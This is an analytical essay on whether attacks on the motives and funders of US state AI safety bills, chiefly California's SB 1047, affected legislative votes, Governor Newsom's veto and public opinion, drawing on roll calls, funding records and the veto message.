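# Did attacks on the sponsors of AI safety bills change votes, vetoes or public opinion?

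## The attacks and how their effect could be measured

Since 2024, legislators in several US states have written bills that would require the makers of the most powerful AI systems to guard against catastrophe. The best known is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it as a bill about how companies develop AI. It would have required developers to take precautions, before training a model and again before releasing it, against "critical harms" such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive models, with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act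 and Illinois's SB 315 came later.

Opponents of these bills have argued about liability, cost and open-source software, and also about the people behind the bills. A motive attack is a claim against a bill based on who backs it, who pays its backers or what they believe, rather than on what the bill says. Such a claim can be true, and voters may have good reason to want to know who paid for a campaign.

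An objection to a bill's content would still apply if a different legislator, with different friends and donors, had introduced the same text. A motive attack would not, which gives a way to tell the two apart.

### Three forms of the attack

Many of the attacks on SB 1047 concerned effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Some of its donors fund work on AI risk. The policy writer Dean Ball published *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (Ball, 2024) in the online magazine Pirate Wires on 21 August 2024, shortly before the bill's final votes. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with EA ties, had co-sponsored the bill, "drafting it in all but name". He partly attributed Wiener's refusal to back down to the movement's "longstanding influence" over him, which he traced to EA money for housing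 campaigns that Wiener had championed. That summer, Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-affiliated groups supporting the bill, as quoted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024).

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, by contrast, criticised SB 1047 on grounds that did not depend on who sponsored it. In a column published on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), she called the bill "well-meaning" but objected that it would hold a developer liable when somebody else misused a model, that its mandatory shutdown mechanism would frighten programmers away from open-source projects, and that university researchers would lose access to models they needed.

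"Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Ball's essay uses it too, but the newsletter From the New World used it more crudely. The newsletter's writer belonged to Alliance for the Future, a group that opposed the bill. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written for the newsletter after Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Lofgren objected only to the bill's content, arguing that little evidence supported it, its thresholds were arbitrary, its liability rules would hurt open-source development, and catastrophic risk was a federal matter. The writer then offered to spell out what she had "implied far more carefully", that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety. Nothing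 in the quoted passage from Lofgren implies that.

The remaining charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot and has backed tougher rules than most of its competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was complaining about state regulation in general and named no bill.

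This attack closely resembles an objection to the bill's content. Goldman reported that opponents of SB 1047 also said it could concentrate AI in a few rich companies. That is a prediction about the bill's effects, which someone could check against its text, whereas Sacks made a claim about intent. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera and a prominent critic of the bill, combined the two in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024). He argued that compliance costs would discourage open models and that some makers of proprietary models had "lobbied intensely" for rules to hobble their open-source competition. But regulatory capture is a poor explanation of who wanted SB 1047, because Goldman counted much of Big Tech among the bill's critics, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June 2024 that regulation of this sort was premature.

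Critics often attack a bill and the people behind it in the same piece. Ball's essay opens with liability and open source, then turns to the altruists. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Li and Ng on the bill's defects, then names the billionaires behind the AI safety movement. A legislator who read either piece and turned against the bill could have done so because of either argument.

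### The money behind the sponsoring groups

In California, the author of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsoring group is an outside organisation that formally backs it. Journalists call both "sponsors", which makes accusations about who wrote what unclear. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) is a joint statement on the veto from the Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

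The attacks have some basis in fact, and the first has the strongest. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, gave the Center for AI Safety $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022), and later another $4,025,729. In October 2023 it gave $1,866,559 as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The three grants, all for general support, total roughly $11 million. A year from October 2023 spans almost the whole life of SB 1047, so critics were right that EA-linked money was helping to sustain the Center while it worked on the bill. Ball's essay did not mention that Open Philanthropy had made the exit grant before Wiener introduced the bill. The separate Action Fund did the lobbying. The Center's policy counsel, quoted by Ball, said the Center had set up the fund after inquiries from policymakers,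 including Wiener.

The other groups fit the description less well. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters, which both fund work on AI risk. But it also lists the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation and others with no particular stake in that cause, and it says it takes no corporate money. Ball's essay doesn't mention Encode or Economic Security California Action.

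After the veto, From the New World linked the Center to the donor Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, as well as to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most readers outside the technology industry don't need to know what effective altruism is to draw a conclusion from Bankman-Fried's name.

### The two super PAC networks

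By 2026 the dispute had moved into congressional elections and involved more money. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light federal rules for AI, started in August 2025 with a reported $100 million behind it (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that its main committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, more than 99% of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The network spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission.

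Public First, run by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, its advocacy arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Like the other side, Public First has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Carson told Bloomberg that the other side's decision to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign was "the forcing function" for his own (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, carried by the Los Angeles Times).

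Estimates of the two networks' spending depend on what is counted. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, spent more than $63 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts only independent expenditures in federal filings and finds $27.9 million for AI-industry committees and $44.4 million for all the committees opposing them.

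Neither network existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so their money cannot explain that veto. In the 2026 campaigns, their money and the attacks reached voters together, sometimes in the same advertisement, which makes the effect of the attacks harder to measure separately.

### Four routes to an effect

The main evidence of whether an attack affected legislators is the roll call, the official record of how each one voted. A persuasive sign would be a legislator who voted for a bill, heard the attack, and then voted against the same text. SB 1047 offers something close to a before-and-after test. The California Senate voted 32–1 for it in May 2024, by Goldman's account, and 29–9 at the end of August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Ball's essay and Tan's jibe both appeared between the two votes, but so did Li's column,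 Lofgren's objections and several rounds of amendments. Researchers would therefore need the speeches, letters and interviews of legislators who switched to learn why they did.

A veto is one person's decision, so statistics can't show whether the attacks influenced it. Statements and documents are more useful. A veto message that complained of outside ideologues would be strong evidence that the attacks mattered, as would testimony from staff or a private letter. Comparison with similar bills also helps. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because of Senator Scott Wiener's allies, he should also have been wary of SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill. The comparison is loose, because the contents of the bill had changed. Wiener's office tied SB 53 to the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, with Li among its leaders.

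In New York, researchers can study what changes the governor sought in a bill as well as whether she signed it. She and the legislature can agree on a chapter amendment, a change that she makes a condition of signing and that the legislature enacts afterwards. Comparing the bill as passed with the amended version shows which clauses she wanted removed. If companies had complained about the same clauses, the bill's content or lobbying is a more likely explanation than distrust of its backers. Distrust could still have made her bargain harder, so the comparison is not conclusive.

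Researchers can measure an attack's effect on voters by polling them before and after it, ideally alongside a similar group who never saw it. An experiment that shows the attack to people at random is better. Either way, researchers must check whether the audience understands the accusation. Surveys can measure claimed awareness, the share of people who say they have heard of something, and checked awareness, the share who can show in follow-up questions that they have. If checked awareness is low, "effective altruist" will mean little to most voters unless the attacker links it to something they recognise. Leading the Future tried this in December 2025 against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was then running for Congress. Its advertisement said that groups funded by Bankman-Fried backed him, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million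 play to influence the 2026 elections* found inaccurate.

Election results are a poor substitute for polls. The Los Angeles Times reported that Think Big also attacked Bores over his former job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. His defeat in the June 2026 primary could be partly due to that, or to the sheer volume of advertising. Attacks might even help their target, which a test that looks only for damage would miss. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that becoming the super PAC's first target had given Bores "a nice boost".

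Deterrence is the hardest effect to study, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no roll call. Researchers can count new bills before and after a campaign, check whether sponsors try again, and ask legislators whether they dropped an idea and why. Sponsors who try again are easy to find, but they are the ones the attacks didn't deter. Wiener returned with SB 53, but a colleague who saw how he was treated in 2024 and chose to work on housing instead would not appear in any record of AI legislation.

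Most of the testimony so far about lawmakers' fear comes from interested parties and is about money. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat of the cryptocurrency campaign. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" lawmakers. Neither says that anyone feared being called a doomer.

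Questions about a group's motives can also cost it money. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Fortune (2025) quoted a recipient who said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had demanded a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". The legal bills alone might make a small group retreat, even if the accusation persuaded no one.

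### Rival causes

In nearly every case, objections to the bill's content, lobbying, campaign money or party politics could also explain the outcome. Some of the bills' critics had no quarrel with anyone's motives. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator organised open letters against SB 1047, backed by many start-ups, and Wiener told Goldman that the industry had hired "excellent lobbyists". From August 2025 onwards, campaign money makes the effect of the attacks harder to measure. Party politics is the most serious complication in November 2026, when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that in such a year the effects of the money and of the wave "are hard to separate", and the effect of a message that the money paid for is harder still to isolate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, likewise describe national political conditions that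 no amount of industry spending could overcome.

Selection bias is another problem. Opponents focus their attacks on the bills that threaten them most and that they think they can stop, and these bills would have had trouble passing anyway. Across a large set of bills, attacks on sponsors' motives could therefore be correlated with defeats even if no attack ever changed anyone's mind.

The veto of SB 1047 does not by itself show that the attacks on the bill's backers worked. The governor faced objections from Li, Ng, much of the technology industry and senior members of his own party, which gave him enough reason to veto the bill even if nobody had mentioned effective altruism. Crediting the attacks would require some evidence that he would have signed the bill without them.

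An official statement that doesn't mention the sponsors' motives is weak evidence that the attacks failed. A governor who privately distrusted a bill's backers would still have every reason to explain a veto by the bill's contents, such as its thresholds, because that sounds like ordinary government business, while complaining about donors would invite a quarrel. Suppose, for illustration, that a governor would keep quiet about motives 85% of the time if the attacks had swayed them and 95% of the time if they had not. Someone who began at even odds that the attacks had worked should still put the chance at about 47% after reading a veto message that didn't mention motives. We would learn far more if an official repeated the accusation in public.

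## The votes on California's SB 1047 in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature voted on it ten times between April and the end of August, in committee and on the floor, and it passed each time. The best-known attacks on the people behind the bill came in the summer, so the spring votes give a rough baseline for judging the later ones.

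### What the bill required

CalMatters' *SB 1047* summarises the final text. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol, which the state's Attorney General could read in full. The developer could not have released a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From January 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, who could sue. The bill would have legally protected employees who reported violations and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, it also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying a model.

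The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations updating the definition of a covered model. It would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, once the legislature had set aside money for it.

Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, credits the three groups with much of the bill's detail. That comes close to Ball's complaint about who drafted the bill, although the blog's writer supported it. But the blog attributes CalCompute to Economic Security California Action, which the writer calls a generic progressive non-profit with no part in the AI safety movement. At least one large piece of the bill therefore had nothing to do with effective altruism.

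### Ten votes

An ordinary California bill needs a majority of all the seats in each house, which is 21 of 40 in the Senate (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2024) and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members.

The ayes and noes below come from the bill's official history, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. For the stages up to July, LegiScan's *Votes* also records the members who did not vote.

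| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations, to place the bill on the suspense file | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8 | 0 | 3 |
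| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11 | 3 | not given |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The Assembly figures for 28 August add up to 79, which implies one vacant seat.

Other published counts differ slightly from the official record, which has the Assembly vote as 48–16 and the final Senate vote as 30–9. LAist reported the Assembly vote as 41–9 on the day, probably because some members added their votes after the bill had reached the 41 it needed. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49–15 in its press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. That total matches the official one, so one member may have switched from aye to no after the release went out. Wiener's office announced the final Senate vote as 29–9, one aye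 fewer than the official count.

The suspense file, which appears in the table for May, is a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The Appropriations committee of each house later decides on its whole list in one sitting, and it can let a bill die there without a recorded vote. The Assembly's committee put SB 1047 on its list on 7 August. Legislators who had grown uneasy about the bill's backers could have killed it this way on 15 August with little risk to themselves, but the committee amended the bill and passed it 11–3.

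Opposition in the Assembly grew from one stage to the next. Nobody voted no in the June committee. There was then one no among ten votes cast in Judiciary, three among 14 in Appropriations and 16 among 64 on the floor. Different members sat on each committee, so these figures don't show that anyone changed sides.

### The attacks on the calendar

The opponents' first personal target that summer was Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who founded the Center for AI Safety. In July, critics alleged that his equity in an AI safety company gave him a conflict of interest. SB 1047 would have forced developers to pay for yearly audits, so a company that sold safety work might have gained from the law.

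Hendrycks responded by giving the equity away. The estimate that it was worth about $20 million comes from Astral Codex Ten, which takes his side and dismisses his accusers as "trolls". Giving up the stake removed the financial interest behind the allegation but did not address the wider complaint that he and his funders held extreme beliefs about AI. The bill won the next three votes, on 15, 28 and 29 August.

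Li published her column on 6 August. California members of Congress then wrote a letter opposing the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement against it. From the New World attacked "Doomer billionaires" soon after the mid-August amendments, and Ball's essay on Wiener and effective altruism appeared on 21 August. The Assembly voted a week later. Any legislator following the dispute would have seen the attacks on motives and the most prominent objections to the bill's content in the same three weeks.

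The beliefs that opponents ridiculed were already public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They list risks that range from entrenched inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". No committee member voted against the bill, though three did not vote. An opponent who called the bill's backers doomers in August was telling these legislators little that they hadn't already read.

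Legislators could also check the charge of regulatory capture against the companies' positions on the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it only after the legislature had adopted its suggestions. The blog's writer complains that opponents still called the bill a big-company plot.

### From 32–1 to 30–9

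Between the two Senate floor votes, the ayes fell by only two, while the noes rose by eight and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. The simplest explanation is that most of the new noes came from senators who had not voted in May. So the rise in noes doesn't show that the attacks made support collapse.

Party probably accounts for most of them. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* shows that in the Senate Appropriations vote of 16 May, all five Democrats voted aye and the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. If other Republicans did the same on the floor five days later, that would explain the 32–1 count. The Senate passes many bills with few or no noes, but a single no was low for a contested bill. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024) shows other contested bills passing the same morning by 28–8, 27–9 and 30–8, with Jones and Seyarto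 both voting no on the first two. By that standard, the 30–9 vote in August was ordinary for a bill that Republicans disliked, and the 32–1 vote in May was unusual.

Republicans held back in May but opposed the bill in August. The attacks on effective altruists may have contributed to this change, and so may the campaign by technology companies and investors, which had made SB 1047 a national dispute by then. Republican senators also had reason to vote against a Democrat's bill to regulate business, whatever they thought of Wiener's donors.

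Josh Becker, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made the switch that is hardest to explain by party. Open States lists him as one of the five who voted for the bill on 16 May, and he voted against it on 29 August. A successful attack on the sponsors' motives should produce that kind of switch, but so would the other pressures of that summer. Li teaches at Stanford, in Becker's part of the state, and many of the companies that objected have their offices in the same area. We can't tell from his two votes which of these influences mattered.

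The vote totals don't show who else changed their vote, but they do limit how many could have. Ten senators did not vote aye in August, so between two and ten of May's 32 supporters did not vote aye again. The number is probably near the bottom of that range, but it could easily be more than two. For instance, Senator Ben Allen answered none of the first five roll calls transcribed on 21 May. If he also missed the vote on SB 1047 and then voted aye in August, the bill lost three of its earlier supporters and gained him.

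Legislators had little time to explain their votes on the floor. By CalMatters' timings, the Senate spent four minutes on the bill in May and two in August, and the Assembly spent 15. Those 21 minutes include Wiener's presentation and the roll calls. Committees discussed the bill for longer. Assembly Privacy spent 55 minutes on it on 18 June, and Assembly Judiciary spent 42 on 2 July. Both hearings came before August's letters and essays.

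### What else changed over the summer

The bill's text also changed between the Senate's votes in May and August. The official history lists ten amended versions, five of them from after the May vote. A senator who voted aye in May and no in August was therefore voting on a different version, so comparing the two votes can't isolate the effect of the attacks.

THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called the August changes significant. One of them removed a planned Frontier Model Division. In an early draft, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, this new division of the state's technology department would have reviewed annual certifications from developers. Under the final text, developers would instead have sent a statement of compliance to the Attorney General.

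Anthropic had doubts about the earlier version of SB 1047 and proposed changes, then supported the bill after the legislature adopted some of them. This is the best-documented case of a person or organisation publicly changing position on the bill, and the cause was the bill's content. No legislator or company is known to have supported the bill and then said it had turned against it because of effective altruism.

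The amendments also make it harder to explain Becker's vote and the new Republican no votes by the bill's text, because the known changes mostly made the bill milder. Senators who turned against it must have been responding to something outside the text, such as new arguments about its effects, pressure from industry and senior Democrats, or doubts about its backers.

The table lists each distinct reason that prominent opponents gave in three public statements against the bill. It sorts the reasons by whether they concern the bill's content or the motives behind it.

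| Statement | Content | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Li's column of 6 August | 3 | 0 |
| Representative Zoe Lofgren's objections in August | 4 | 0 |
| Chamber of Progress, after the bill passed | 3 | 0 |

Li's and Lofgren's seven reasons ranged from liability for other people's misuse to the view that catastrophic risk was a federal matter. The third statement, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The group's policy director, Todd O'Boyle, argued that the dangers were imaginary, that the bill would hold back California's leading industry and that lawmakers should pursue real wrongdoers instead.

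O'Boyle's phrase "science fiction fantasies" is close to calling the bill's supporters doomers. It counts as content here because he was mocking the scenario, and his criticism would apply whoever had raised it. A stricter reader might count it as an attack on the supporters, which would make the total nine to one. Seven other organisations joined Chamber of Progress in asking for a veto, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

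The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement also drew on criticism of the bill's content. An article quoted by Astral Codex Ten reports that both prominently cited Li's column, and that Pelosi called Li "California's top AI academic and researcher". Wiener's colleagues were thus hearing from senior members of their own party that a respected scientist thought the bill would do damage. That probably gave Democrats in Sacramento more reason to doubt the bill than an essay in Pirate Wires did.

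Three statements are a small sample, and people who sign letters to legislators choose reasons they can defend in public, so the count doesn't show what Lofgren or Pelosi thought of effective altruists. It does show that formal opponents argued about liability, thresholds and evidence, while the accusations about donors and beliefs appeared in magazines, newsletters and social media posts. If legislators absorbed those accusations, it was mostly through their own reading or private conversation.

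The bill's supporters also questioned their opponents' motives. The article quoted by Astral Codex Ten points out that Li had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that led the public campaign against the bill. In a passage he calls conspiratorial, the blog's writer then speculates about Pelosi's technology investments and her family's interest in Wiener's political future. His post appeared after the veto, so it can't have affected any vote. But a legislator who judged the bill by who stood to gain would have found reasons to distrust both sides.

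### How far the roll calls can settle it

The attacks may have changed some members' votes, but not enough to stop the bill in the legislature. Opponents would have needed to take away ten more ayes in the Senate, or eight in the Assembly, to defeat it in the last week of August.

The attacks might still have affected the size of the majority. The Senate passed the final text with three votes more than an override requires, but the Assembly fell six short of the 54 needed. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote. If the attacks kept at least six of them from voting for the bill, they prevented a veto-proof majority. Nothing in the record suggests that this happened. A veto-proof majority would also have made little practical difference, because California's legislature almost never overrides a governor, and the official history shows no attempt to do so after Newsom's veto.

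Abstentions are especially hard to interpret. Members may leave the chamber to avoid offending either side, but they also miss votes because they are in another room. On the morning of 21 May, the senators presiding warned that colleagues were off the floor, and the clerk called absent members again on bill after bill. The Senate's leader, Mike McGuire, voted on some measures and missed others in the same session. Absences also make committee votes hard to interpret. When Wiener presented SB 1047 to the Governmental Organization committee on 23 April, it began as a subcommittee, and he told the chair and vice-chair it was "good to hang out with the two of you", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Eleven members later voted aye, and some of them had probably not heard the presentation.

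The California Chamber of Commerce, which publishes an annual record of legislators' votes, says that no such record can give "the entire story" of a legislator's attitude, and that committees stop many bills before they reach the floor (CalChamber 2024). Becker would be the obvious person to ask about SB 1047. Without his testimony, the attacks, Li's column, the amendments and the technology companies' objections could each explain the one clear Democratic defection about equally well.

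## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047, which the legislature had passed by wide margins. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities all lobbied his office that month. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024) began *SB 1047 Veto Message* by writing that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously.

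Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. It selected them based on their cost and the computation used to train them, and he asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation.

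He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For example, according to a news report quoted in the newsletter thezvi, small models sometimes help to run electrical grids or handle medical records, while large ones may only be answering customers' questions.

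Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. SB 1047 had a way to keep pace, because its Board of Frontier Models could have approved new definitions of a covered model, but Newsom mentioned the board without mentioning that power.

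Newsom accepted the bill's basic premise, writing "I agree with the author" that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom did not mention the bill's sponsors, their funders or their beliefs in his veto message, and he did not repeat the charge of regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to keep rivals out, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that summer. If Newsom had believed this, he would probably have objected to the burden on small companies, but he objected instead that the bill did not cover small models.

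Newsom also called the bill "well-intentioned", but that was probably just politeness. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which was leading the public campaign against the bill, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that it was confident he meant to protect Californians. Newsom's agreement about catastrophe is more informative, because it contradicted the people who dismissed the bill's backers as doomers and he could have vetoed the bill without saying so.

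### What he said beforehand

On 17 September Newsom discussed the bill on stage at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. His interviewer was Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes Newsom worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and saying, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) adds that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

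Newsom spoke of the fear of catastrophe without ridicule. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he told the same audience he felt a responsibility to address "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have", and that even the technology's strongest promoters shared them.

The table compares the remarks that these three outlets reported with the veto message.

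| Consideration | September remarks | Veto message |
|---|---|---|
| California's lead in AI | Yes | Yes |
| Chilling effect on open-source developers | Yes | No |
| Demonstrable against hypothetical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for narrower bills | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller models left out | No | Yes |
| Disregard of where a model is used | No | Yes |
| Sponsoring groups, their funders or beliefs | No | No |

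The two objections that take up most of the veto message were new, and the earlier worry about open source was missing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi and supported the bill, found this absurd because the governor had warned that the bill would hurt smaller developers and then vetoed it for not covering them.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than Mowshowitz allows. Newsom argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its risk, but he did not ask for the bill's duties to cover small models too. Someone who shares his view of size could favour rules for hospitals and power companies that use AI while wanting to spare the programmers who release open models. But this doesn't explain why he waited until the veto to make this argument.

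In an interview with the Los Angeles Times at the conference, Newsom described standing backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the outcome of this kind of bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant this literally, a private conversation could have decided whether he signed, and his public statements would be weak evidence of why he vetoed the bill.

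Other people thought Newsom had already made up his mind. According to Mowshowitz, the bill's chances of becoming law on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% on the day of the Dreamforce interview. Dean Ball, whose August essay had attacked the bill's backers, said afterwards that the "chilling effect" remark had made a veto obvious. If they were right, Newsom was leaning towards a veto nearly two weeks before he issued it, when the reasons he was giving were about industry and open source.

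### The case for taking him at his word

Ball was one of the few commentators who believed at least part of the message. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he wrote that Newsom was wise to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". Its requirement that data centres check their customers, for example, had received almost no public discussion. He also took seriously Newsom's promise to regulate AI further, which worried him because he thought rules for each use of AI would overwhelm businesses with paperwork.

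Newsom's record gives this reading some support. Ball notes that, by Newsom's own count, he signed 17 other AI bills that session, many aimed at particular uses such as deepfakes. An earlier executive order required would-be state contractors to document how they used generative AI, so he had favoured regulating uses well before SB 1047 reached him. He also followed through by convening an expert working group on frontier models that September, as Senator Scott Wiener's office confirms, and by signing Wiener's next AI safety bill in 2025.

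The bill's supporters did not believe the veto message. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held the opinion Newsom had expressed, since opponents had wanted smaller models left out and supporters had gladly agreed. One of the blog's anonymous sources suggested that Newsom meant to regulate applications, which is close to Ball's reading. The blogger replied that such rules would not stop a terrorist group from adapting a powerful model, the sort of danger the bill addressed. That is a good argument against Newsom's policy, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, because politicians often sincerely support policies that have good arguments against them.

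Newsom's lack of interest in changing the bill is harder to explain. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. But when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the day before he vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that its supporters had not accepted them. If the coverage of smaller models had been his only objection to SB 1047, he could have told Wiener so. Wiener had a stake in the bill, however, so his account may be biased, and if Newsom objected to the bill's whole approach, he may have seen nothing worth negotiating.

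### Lobbying by people close to the governor

Most supporters blamed the technology industry. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, told the Los Angeles Times that the veto showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Politico's report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) cites Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety, who said supporters had been up against an industry unused to substantive regulation. The report also found that the bill's opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom.

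White and Korte do not name those people. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whom it calls a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Lovely's *Lies and deception* also says the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers, but does not name the adviser. Both articles are polemics in favour of the bill. Politico's more cautious report makes the hiring plausible, but none of the three says what Kinney told the governor or whether they discussed the bill.

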